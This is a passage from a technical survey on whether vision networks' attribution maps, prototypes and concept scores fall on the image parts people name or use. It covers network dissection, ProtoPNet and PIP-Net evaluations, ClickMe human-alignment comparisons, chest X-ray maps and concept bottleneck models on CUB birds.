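The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a concept and the filter's region each cover 0.5% of all pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 8% of the region lies on the concept. This is about 15 times better than chance, but few people would call such a filter a wing detector. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays the same with other thresholds, so the count is more useful for comparing networks than for deciding how many parts a network has learned.

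They also tested the idea that meaningful filters are nothing special. Call the layer's output $f(x)$ and the rest of the network $g$. A random rotation $Q$ turns the 256 filters into 256 mixtures, and the rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r), \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network, whose filters are mixtures of the original ones, classifies every picture as the original network does. But in an AlexNet trained on scenes, rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. The image patches that activate a mixture most strongly may look coherent, but mixtures match labelled concepts much less often than the original filters do. Ordinary training therefore produces some filters that match concepts, even though the network could be just as accurate without them.

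A concept without its own filter may still be present in the layer. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than a network needs concepts, so at least some concepts must involve several filters. For each concept they learned a set of weights $w_k$ for the filters' thresholded responses:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, [A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the response of filter $k$ at place $x$, and $T_k$ is the filter's 0.5% cut-off. The bracket is 1 if the response exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Places with a value above one half belong to the predicted mask.

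On average, weighted combinations of filters outlined concepts better than the best single filters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, combinations of 8 filters worked best for parts, compared with 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many filters also contributed to several unrelated concepts.

These results show that the layer contains enough information to locate many parts roughly. They don't show that the network combines the filters in the same way, because Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from hand-drawn masks. The filter combinations of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues have the same limitation. Switching off filters gives better evidence on this point because it measures the effect on the class score, but the name of each filter still comes from ten pictures.

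### How a prototype network works

Prototype networks are designed to avoid this guesswork by making the comparison with parts a step in the classification. The first widely used one was ProtoPNet, mentioned above in the tests on synthetic birds. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) explains how it works.

A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. In their version the grid has 7 by 7 cells, and the vector $z_{ij}$ in each cell has 128 numbers. A prototype $p_m$ is another vector of 128 numbers, which the network learns. The similarity between the prototype and each cell depends on the distance between the two vectors:

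$$a_m(i,j) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{ij} - p_m \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_{ij} - p_m \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small and prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7. Next, the network keeps the highest similarity anywhere on the grid, a step called max pooling, and adds up these values with a learned weight for each class $c$:

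$$s_m = \max_{i,j}\, a_m(i,j), \qquad y_c = \sum_m w_{c,m}\, s_m$$

The class score depends on how well each prototype matches its best cell. The position of that cell is used only in the explanation, which shows the user the matching area of the picture beside the training patch that the prototype came from, with the message "this looks like that".

Each class has its own prototypes, usually ten per bird species. During training, one term in the objective pulls each picture's features towards a prototype of the right class, and another pushes them away from the prototypes of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training picture of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as a patch of that picture.

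This procedure uses no information about parts, so any patch that is common in pictures of one species and rare in pictures of the others will satisfy the training objective, whether it shows a beak, the border between head and wing, or the reeds behind the bird.

PIP-Net, a later design, does more to encourage parts that people can name. It treats each feature map as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors. At every cell, the prototypes' scores must sum to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to just one prototype. The network also trains on pairs of altered copies of the same picture, learning to assign matching patches to the same prototype. This should favour features that survive changes in lighting and colour, but PIP-Net too is trained without part labels.

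### Does a prototype stay on one part?

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a design in which classes share prototypes, on the CUB bird pictures. For the five most active prototypes in each test picture, they drew a box around the highlighted pixels and recorded which annotated parts fell inside. Consistency across pictures was generally low, and only slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype typically seemed to represent one thing in a single picture but covered several across the test set. Accuracy was lower than in the original publications, by 5 to 10 percentage points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and by 8 for PIP-Net, so better-trained versions might be more consistent.

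PIP-Net looked much better in its original evaluation, which measured purity. This is the share of the ten patches with the strongest response to a prototype that show the most common part. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists test scores on the CUB birds of 0.93 for PIP-Net, 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.36 for ProtoPool. So for a typical ProtoPNet prototype, the most common part appears in fewer than half of the ten patches.

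Schlinge and colleagues note that purity uses only the ten nearest training patches, whereas their score covers the test set. The same effect led to a count of 59 parts in AlexNet instead of 34.

PIP-Net's purity also depends heavily on the underlying network. The original uses a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each 8 pixels across on a picture 224 pixels wide. When Janusz and colleagues used the more common grid of 7 by 7, with cells 32 pixels across, the purity fell to 0.34. They also kept most of the underlying network fixed, so the coarser grid may not explain the whole drop. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, cite another comparison, in which PIP-Net's purity is 0.92 with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and 0.63 with the older ResNet-50.

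A prototype can also have high purity and still mix different things. Michalski and colleagues call a prototype inconsistent if its strongest patches contain two separate groups that show different things, with at least two patches in each. A prototype whose strongest patches show eight throats and two heads would have a purity of 0.8 and still be inconsistent. They found PIP-Net prototypes of this kind, including one that combined throats and heads of different colours. To fix them, they have a user sort the patches into two groups and then split the prototype, so a person has to supply the distinction that the class labels did not.

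### Changing the pixels outside the patch

Consistency and purity take the highlighted patch at face value. A further test asks whether the prototype's score depends on that patch at all. Schlinge and colleagues draw a box around the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels, add random noise to everything outside it, and run the network again. If the patch contains all the evidence for the prototype, its similarity score should hardly change:

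$$\mathrm{change} = \frac{|s_m(x) - s_m(\bar{x})|}{s_m(x)}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the picture with the noise. The highlighted box should also stay where it was, and its shift is measured as 1 minus the IoU of the old and new boxes.

In ProtoPNet's original figures, the highlighted patch is an enlarged version of the 7 by 7 similarity map. This assumes that each cell in the map contains information only about the matching area of the picture, although its receptive field is much larger. Schlinge and colleagues instead traced the similarity score back to the pixels. Even so, ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to changes over a broader area than this method highlighted. PIP-Net had the closest match between the highlighted regions and the areas its prototypes responded to.

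Janusz and colleagues report figures from the Spatial Misalignment Benchmark, which works on the same principle. Their model, ProtoQuant, sorts the feature vectors of an existing, unchanged network into a fixed set of prototypes. The table also includes three other prototype networks, TesNet, InfoDisent and ProtoViT. A vision transformer, the alternative to a convolutional network, divides the picture into patches and computes the features of each patch using information from all the others.

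| Model | Underlying network | Change in similarity | Shift of the region | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Convolutional | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | Convolutional | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | Convolutional | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoQuant | Convolutional | 6.8% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| InfoDisent | Transformer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
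| ProtoViT | Transformer | 2.9% | 21.7% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant | Transformer | 0.1% | 20.3% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

ProtoPNet's similarity scores changed by almost a quarter although the highlighted patch stayed the same, and its accuracy fell by 8.2 points. The prototype was therefore responding to more than the patch the user sees. This is a more serious problem than low purity, because it would remain even if every patch clearly showed a beak.

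The transformers have steadier similarity scores, but their other results are mixed. With ProtoQuant on a transformer, the similarity hardly changed, while the highlighted region shifted by a fifth. Janusz and colleagues blame inaccurate methods of drawing the region. If they are right, the prototype may be stable, but the picture of it is unreliable. Apart from ProtoQuant, InfoDisent had the steadiest scores and regions, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. Its prototypes moved by almost 14 places on average when ranked by similarity, so very small changes in the scores were apparently enough to reorder them. ProtoQuant's own developers made the comparison, and the underlying networks differ in more than the type of prototype, so the ranking deserves some caution.

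### Prototypes on the background

Some prototypes lie on the background instead of the object. ProtoPNet's designers proposed removing these after training. When Schlinge and colleagues applied this pruning on the CUB birds, it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes but left many background prototypes in place. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that the removed prototypes still mattered to the classification. But the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence.

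In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) found the same problem in a network for detecting manipulated faces. They trained a standard ProtoPNet with 50 prototypes on frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with four kinds of manipulation. Of the ten prototypes they illustrate, eight responded to the background, two to the cheeks and none to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network still classified 93.24% of the test frames correctly.

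The two cheek prototypes also show that prototypes can be redundant. ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't prevent several prototypes of a class from matching the same feature, and several will match a feature that separates the classes well. Lin and Wright show a class in the CUB bird dataset with six of its ten prototypes on nearly identical patches of wing. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten prototypes were on the background.

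Their remedy adds ten attention heads to the architecture, parallel branches that each combine information from across the grid differently. Each head works with only one prototype per class, so each of a class's ten prototypes is compared with a different set of features. An added training term rewards a head for matching its own prototypes better than those of the other heads. With this constraint, the illustrated face prototypes covered the cheeks, nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows.

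Lin and Wright measure the improvement with two scores. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that land on at least one annotated part with the share of parts that at least one prototype captures. On the faces, it rose from 0.288 to between 0.567 and 0.654, depending on the size of the heads. Diversity is higher when prototypes on the same part overlap less and when the prototypes spread evenly over the parts. It hardly improved on the faces, from 0.312 to between 0.294 and 0.378. On the birds, with heads of the middle size, coverage rose from 0.443 to 0.589 and diversity rose from 0.152 to 0.277.

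Like recall, coverage does not penalise regions that are too large, because a face prototype counts as capturing a part whenever its region includes more than half of that part. The version with the highest coverage on the faces also had the lowest diversity, lower than the standard ProtoPNet's, so some of the gain in coverage may come from larger regions rather than better-placed ones.

Accuracy on the faces barely changed with the constraint, going from 93.19% to 93.75%. This small change is hard to reconcile with Lin and Wright's argument that the background prototypes prevent the standard network from learning the features that reveal a manipulation. The background may contain traces of the manipulation. The features in a background cell may also carry information about the nearby face, in which case the prototypes already depended on the face and only their highlighted patches were in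 the wrong place.

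## Do the regions behind a class decision match the regions people use?

People can name a cardinal's tail and feet, but they may need only its head to recognise it. Part labels record what people can name, and most scores described so far compare maps with those labels. A map for the class "cardinal" that covers only the head would miss most of the labelled parts, but might cover exactly the parts a person would use.

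### A game for finding the evidence people use

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected this evidence with an online game called ClickMe. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category name above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. After the first click, the program places bubbles of 14 by 14 pixels wherever the cursor goes until the round ends, so players have to choose their path with some care.

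As a player paints, a neural network tries to recognise the object from the painted areas alone. The program enlarges these areas to shorten the rounds. A round ends when the right category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earn more points when the network succeeds faster, and the best players won gift cards. The network ran out of time in about half of the rounds, but Linsley's team kept the maps from those rounds too.

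In 2017, 1,235 people made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. The importance of a pixel $p$ is the share of the photograph's $n$ players who painted it:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} b_k(p)$$

Here $b_k(p)$ is 1 if player $k$ painted the pixel and 0 otherwise. Each photograph has only about 2.4 players on average, so these maps are rough. On animals, people nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, whose faces barely stand out. On vehicles and other objects, they favoured the front and distinctive parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels.

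Players may have learned which regions helped the network instead of painting the ones they would use themselves. Linsley and colleagues checked for this among the 200 most frequent players. The network recognised 53.64% of the objects in the first half of their rounds and 53.61% in the second half, so players did not improve with practice. Ten photographs also had maps from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which a second person did the guessing. The maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59, about as high as that between two ClickMe players.

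A painted region records only what players believe is informative. To test whether people can recognise objects from these regions, Linsley and colleagues showed 120 people pictures with most of the pixels hidden and asked whether each contained an animal. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people had 550 milliseconds to answer. Half saw the regions that ClickMe players had painted. The others saw regions from Salicon, a dataset of mouse movements by people looking at pictures without any task.

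With the ClickMe regions, people reached their best performance when they could see 6% of the picture, but with the Salicon regions they had to see all of it. The painted regions are therefore enough for a quick decision, and some other conspicuous regions work less well. This doesn't prove that people need the painted regions, because a different 6% of the picture might also be enough. The decision was also easy, because the non-animals were tables, couches, refrigerators and umbrellas. Telling a bird from a refrigerator takes less detail than telling two species of bird apart.

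### How well people agree

Two players rarely paint exactly the same region, which limits how closely we can expect a network to match them. Linsley and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and compares the rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it needs no threshold. After some blurring, the maps of two random players who had painted the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58. For players who had painted different photographs, the average was 0.18, presumably above 0 because objects tend to be near the middle of the picture.

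To allow for human disagreement, researchers divide a network's correlation with people by the correlation of people with one another:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\rho(\text{network}, \text{people})}{\rho(\text{people}, \text{people})}$$

A score of 100% means that the network's map agrees with people's maps as well as people's maps agree with each other. A network could in principle score higher, because averaging over several players removes some of the noise in each player's map and could make the average easier to match than any one player's map. Even a player's map of a completely different photograph would score about 31% by Linsley's figures (0.18 divided by 0.58).

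### Eighty-four classifiers

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 ImageNet classifiers. The researchers chose the plain gradient of Simonyan and colleagues because it works the same way for every network and has no settings to tune. To measure human agreement, they repeatedly split the players in half and compared the two halves' maps; the average correlation was 0.66.

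DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched people's maps most closely, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. The networks' maps generally included more of the surroundings than people's did. People focused on animals' faces and on the parts that make an object useful, like the blade of a shovel.

Fel's team also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre and takes no account of the individual picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks produced maps that were a better guide than this average to where people look for evidence.

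Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network in the comparison, at 85.8%, and had an alignment of 22%. The patch-based BagNet33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63.0%.

Fel and colleagues found the same decline after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16. Gradient maps are often speckled, and shrinking them averages out this fine noise, so more speckle in the newer networks probably doesn't explain the decline by itself. They also found the decline with the smaller but more reliable set of 200 Clicktionary maps.

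Their third test measured accuracy instead of using attribution maps of the networks. They showed 199 people and the networks between 1% and 100% of the region that people had marked as important, hid the rest behind noise, and recorded how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. Again the more accurate networks tended to behave less like people, and BagNet33 came closest. But the networks had not been trained on pictures made mostly of noise, so part of the difference may come from how they handle unfamiliar pictures.

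The map scores and this behavioural score are only loosely related. Across the ordinary networks, the behavioural score had a correlation of 0.51 with ClickMe alignment and 0.21 with Clicktionary alignment. The Clicktionary correlation was weaker and not statistically significant, even though Clicktionary supplied the regions used in the behavioural test. A network can evidently have a fairly human-looking map without using the marked region as people do.

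Fel and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. The newest networks may be better than people at ImageNet and use evidence that people miss, or they may exploit shortcuts in the dataset. Another possible reason is that the gradient is poorly suited to some architectures.

For one vision transformer, the gradient map had an alignment of 28.7%, while a map built from the same network's attention weights had a correlation of 0.39 with people's maps. The attention map is the better match whether or not the 0.39 already allows for disagreement among people. The two maps measure slightly different things, because attention weights show where the network gathers information rather than what raises the class score.

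The newest networks in this comparison date from early 2022. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the comparison's conclusion that there is a trade-off between accuracy and alignment.

### On the object, or on the right part of it?

*Explanation Alignment*, a larger comparison by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, gives less clear results. It scored 195 ImageNet classifiers that had between 1 million and 200 million parameters and differed in accuracy by up to more than 25 percentage points. The human reference was a box around the object, so a map could score well by covering a bird's tail, which a ClickMe player would probably have left unpainted.

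They used gradient maps for all the networks and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers, and scored both kinds of map with IoU and the pointing game. Some accurate networks had low scores, and some networks with high scores were inaccurate. This differs from the decline that Fel and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because a network can still rely on the object while relying less on the parts people prefer. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples only by their red colour. Its map would lie on the apple, but the network would fail to recognise a green one.

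The scores depended heavily on the attribution method. A network's average IoU was between 0 and 0.2 with gradients, and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient maps tend to show rectangular blocks that follow their patches. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across the two architectures. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, as the two rankings of the networks had a correlation of 0.90.

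Bang and colleagues tested whether a good match also helps a network with new tasks, as it might if the network had learned to see objects as people do. They gave each network a single example of each category in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The networks' performance was unrelated to their alignment on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 pictures mostly contain one object and little else, so a network may have few chances to be misled by the background.

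### The same labels can lead to different parts

In a smaller experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three networks with the same architecture and training data to decide whether a face is smiling. The table shows how often the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on each part of the face.

| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% |
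| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% |

Most people would point to the mouth as the sign of a smile, so network A looks right and network B looks odd, although their accuracy is almost the same. But smiling also changes the cheeks and the skin around the nose, and the class labels don't favour any one of these signs over the others. The exact percentages may be imprecise because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse and the nose is just above the mouth, but the contrast between 84.0% and 0.2% is hard to explain by the grid alone.

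The training data can also move the region off the relevant part altogether. Bang and colleagues trained another network on faces chosen so that black hair nearly always went with a smile and blond hair with no smile. On test pictures with a similar bias, the network was 93.6% accurate, and the peak of its map never fell on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, the peak fell on the mouth in 26.3% of pictures. When hair colour no longer predicted the answer, the biased network's accuracy dropped to 66.2%. Both its map and this drop in accuracy indicate that it relied on something other than the mouth.

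### Learning the pictures as well as the labels

These networks all learned through discriminative training, which teaches a network $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$. Such training rewards any evidence that tells one class from another. Generative training teaches $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself, so the network has to account for what pictures generally look like, including details that don't help separate the classes.

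Comparisons of the two approaches usually involve networks that also differ in architecture, size and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this with joint energy models, which use one ordinary classifier for both purposes. If $f(x)[y]$ is the network's score for class $y$, the model defines

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

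where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives $p(y \mid x)$, which is exactly the output of a normal classifier. The logarithm of the joint probability then splits into one term for each kind of learning:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it sums over all possible pictures. The training procedure avoids this calculation by generating artificial pictures. It changes a starting picture in 20 small, slightly random steps towards one the network scores as more probable. The network then learns to score real pictures above these artificial ones.

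A single number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the discriminative objective $L_D$ and the generative objective $L_G$:

$$L = \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \nabla L_D \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L_G \rVert}\, L_G + (1-\alpha)\, L_D$$

The fraction puts the two gradients on the same scale, since one can otherwise be many times larger than the other. The network learns only from labels at $\alpha = 0$ and only from pictures at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the generative objective's contribution to the weight update is three sevenths as large as the discriminative objective's.

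Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the same architecture and ImageNet pictures. None of the networks saw a ClickMe map during training. Their attribution maps agreed best with ClickMe at $\alpha = 0.3$ and less well at both ends. With labels alone, the attribution maps were diffuse and fragmented. At 0.3 they were more concentrated on the regions people had painted, and at higher values they became less selective again.

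The decline towards $\alpha = 1$ is unsurprising. A network at that end never learned to use labels, so its map can't show what distinguishes one class from another. The improvement from 0 to 0.3 is more informative, because it shows that changing the objective can bring maps closer to the regions people use without giving the network any information about those regions.

How far this applies to other networks is uncertain. Each value of $\alpha$ had only two training runs, all within one family of architectures, so the exact position of the peak could easily shift. To save computation, the networks worked on compressed pictures from a fixed autoencoder, a network that encodes a picture in fewer numbers and reconstructs it, so the gradient had to pass back through the reconstruction step to reach the pixels. Compression alone doesn't explain the result, since all 11 settings used it and the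 autoencoder by itself did worse than the mixed networks.

The best mixture also depended on the test. On five other tests of similarity to people, such as judgements of how glossy a surface is, the best value of $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.8. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that the best value is lower for ClickMe because players choose features that separate categories, which is what models learn from labels. They acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

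### Robust training, pretraining and attention

One might expect two other training methods to help. In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, which should make it rely less on fragile details. In self-supervised pretraining, it learns from pictures without labels, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same photograph.

Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks, including 13 trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes and 6 trained with self-supervision. None of them exceeded DenseNet121's 38%, so neither approach came close to human agreement. This sets an upper limit, but measuring the effect of either method would require pairs of networks that differ only in how they were trained, as in the experiment with joint energy models.

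Architecture may also affect the match. Linsley and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 and two versions with attention modules, which learn to strengthen some features and weaken others. All three learned only from class labels. They then compared ClickMe maps with the strength of each network's internal activity at each location. The alignment was 43.6% for the standard network and about 64% for both attention versions. One attention version made more classification errors than the standard network and the other made fewer, so the better match did not depend on better accuracy.

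This result is less certain than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper Linsley and colleagues say the standard network matched the attention network at about 63%. Zeiler and Fergus's examples also showed that activity is a poor guide to what the class score depends on. Training one of the attention networks directly on ClickMe maps raised its alignment to 88.6%, a far larger and clearer change.

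### Chest X-rays and expert readers

In medicine, attribution maps are compared with the judgments of experts, who also disagree about where the evidence is. For one benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of chest X-rays, and three other radiologists outlined them again. The second group's overlap with the first provides a human baseline for attribution maps, which can also be scored against the first group's outlines.

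Grad-CAM, used with DenseNet121, generally did best of seven attribution methods. Its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists', averaged over the ten findings. In the pointing game, where the radiologists also chose a single point for each finding, its score was 29% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower than theirs.

The gap varied between findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps had more than twice the radiologists' IoU. Radiologists have to judge where the edges of such findings lie, and even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed best, their IoU was only 0.72. In the pointing game, which doesn't depend on edges, the maps did not score significantly higher than the radiologists on any finding.

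The maps could be poor even when the network classified well. It detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the peak of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Tubes are long and thin, and the maps were generally worse for findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, can't trace a tube even if the network relies only on the tube. The network may also have recognised these patients by other signs in the image.

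## Does the region for a named concept fall on the part it names?

A concept such as "wing pattern" names a part for its map to fall on, while a class does not. Concept bottleneck models score dozens of such concepts, and *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out an implicit assumption behind these models, that a concept's representation will locate the concept as well as detect it. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because the model gets photographs, concept labels and species names but no information about where anything is.

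### From a few heatmaps to a distance in pixels

Besides the "wing pattern" map that covered the whole bird, Margeloiu and colleagues drew maps for "leg colour" that missed the leg. They got this result with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. But all three methods rely on the network's gradients and could share a fault, which could still explain the misplaced maps.

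The wing map covered the entire bird under both joint and independent training, so pressure to predict the species can't be the only cause. In joint training, a model learns the concepts and the species together, so mistakes about the species also change the concept scores. Independent training avoids this because the model learns to score concepts only from concept labels.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) tested how much the attribution method matters. They added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. LRP tends to mark connected areas, whereas integrated gradients produces speckle. The CUB dataset has keypoints but no part boxes, so they adapted the pointing game to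 measure the average distance in pixels between the keypoint and the pixel with the highest attribution.

For most bird parts, the distance was about a third larger with integrated gradients than with LRP or the plain gradient, so the choice of method had made the earlier maps look worse. But the distance with LRP was still around 100 pixels, on pictures 299 pixels wide. As a rough comparison, a random pixel in a picture that size is on average 114 pixels from the centre. The maps generally covered the whole bird however the model was trained, and the eye was the feature that stood out most often.

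### Four kinds of model on eight networks

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this observation into a benchmark. They cropped each CUB photograph to the bird, drew a map for every concept the bird has, and placed a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's peak. The concept passes if the keypoint of the right part lies inside the box:

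$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} \big[\, k_c(x) \in B_c(x) \,\big]$$

Here $I_c$ is the set of pictures with concept $c$, $k_c(x)$ is the keypoint and $B_c(x)$ is the box. The maps came from Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM that gave the existing models their best results.

Standard concept bottleneck models scored between 18.9% and 26.2% on five convolutional networks, and between 11.7% and 13.7% on three transformers. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, a box around a random pixel would contain the keypoint up to 16% of the time. The transformers did no better than that, but Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks and may not suit transformers. The model with the lowest score identified species most accurately, at 81.5%.

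Three variants had the same weakness to different degrees. One replaces the graded concept scores with yes-or-no answers, another gets its concepts from a language model instead of human annotators, and a third adds concepts to an already trained network. The third reached 46.4% on one convolutional network but only 10.7% on a transformer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from unrelated regions. The benchmark alone can't establish this, because it depends on Grad-CAM++ locating the evidence correctly. But they also give an example that doesn't depend on any map. For one bird, the model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and the Grad-CAM map for this concept highlighted the underparts. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

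### Hiding the part

That was a single photograph. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, made the same kind of comparison across a dataset. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it, and they say a model respects locality if only those pixels affect the concept's score. To test this, they hid the part that belongs to concept $j$ and measured how far the score $g_j$ moved. Then they hid the part that belongs to an unrelated concept $j'$ and measured the same score again:

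$$\text{relevant} = \big|g_j(x_{\setminus j}) - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = \big|g_j(x_{\setminus j'}) - g_j(x)\big|$$

In a test on the CUB bird images, all pixels within 30% of the picture's width from the part's centre were blacked out, except those closer to another part. Hiding the part the concept names changed the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, presumably because the model could infer it from the rest of the bird.

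The test can detect a difference when there is one. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are whole objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095.

Some of the similarity on birds may arise because the average includes concepts the bird doesn't have. The score for "red wing" on a blue bird is already close to zero, so hiding the wing can hardly lower it. Black patches, like the grey squares in occlusion, may also disturb every score a little. Neither effect explains why covering the tail didn't affect the model's correct prediction of its colour. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on models that get their concepts without human labels. The scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

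A more extreme test shows that correlated concepts aren't the only cause. Raman and colleagues made pictures in which each position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so knowing one shape doesn't help predict another. They searched for the change to the rest of the picture that would move a concept's score the most. In networks with seven layers, such changes moved the score by more than 0.9 out of 1, even though these networks classified every shape correctly. These worst-case changes would hardly ever appear in a real photograph, but they show that a concept's score can depend on pixels elsewhere even when the network is perfectly accurate.

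### Errors in the concept labels

CUB's labels may also be at fault. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) checked them before testing any models. Each photograph's instance-level labels come from one paid online worker, who recorded which of 312 attributes were present, with a certainty from 1 to 4. Most researchers, like Margeloiu and colleagues, instead use 112 class-level labels, which come from a majority vote among the photographs of each species and apply to all of them.

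The two kinds of label agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Low certainty is not the main reason for the disagreement. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the most certain labels, about 55% of the total, agreement rose just to 84%.

Many disagreements occur because the part is out of sight. A species may have yellow legs, but they can be behind a branch or outside the frame. Others occur because birds of one species differ. Furby and colleagues had already noticed that male and female mallards get the same labels although they look quite different. The majority vote removes the less common attributes, and this causes more disagreements than hidden parts do. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. The workers also made mistakes, such as labelling the body and tail in a photograph that shows only a bird's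 head.

A model trained on class-level labels can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its list. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that predicted concepts from what each photograph shows would agree with the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so the roughly 95% that standard models achieve must come partly from recognising the species. This is probably right, but 82% isn't a strict limit, because a model could correctly identify a concept in a photograph that a worker had mislabelled, and so match the class-level label where the worker didn't.

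The best classifier given only the instance-level concept labels, with no picture, named the right bird species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The standard concept bottleneck model in the audit reached 72.6% when trained on class-level labels. The extra accuracy might come from details that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the exact shade of a wing, or from evidence unrelated to the named concepts.

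### Tracing a score to one patch

To see where the evidence for each concept lies without using an attribution method, Saralajew and colleagues built a model on BagNet-33, a version of the patch-based network that did well on the synthetic birds. Each cell of BagNet-33's last grid has a receptive field of only 33 by 33 pixels, whereas in most networks it covers much of the picture. The model compares the feature vector $z_i(u,v)$ in each cell with a learned vector $p_i$ for the concept, and the score is the best match:

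$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big)$$

The winning cell gives the location directly. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so the centre of the patch is at

$$c_x = 16 + 8v, \qquad c_y = 16 + 8u$$

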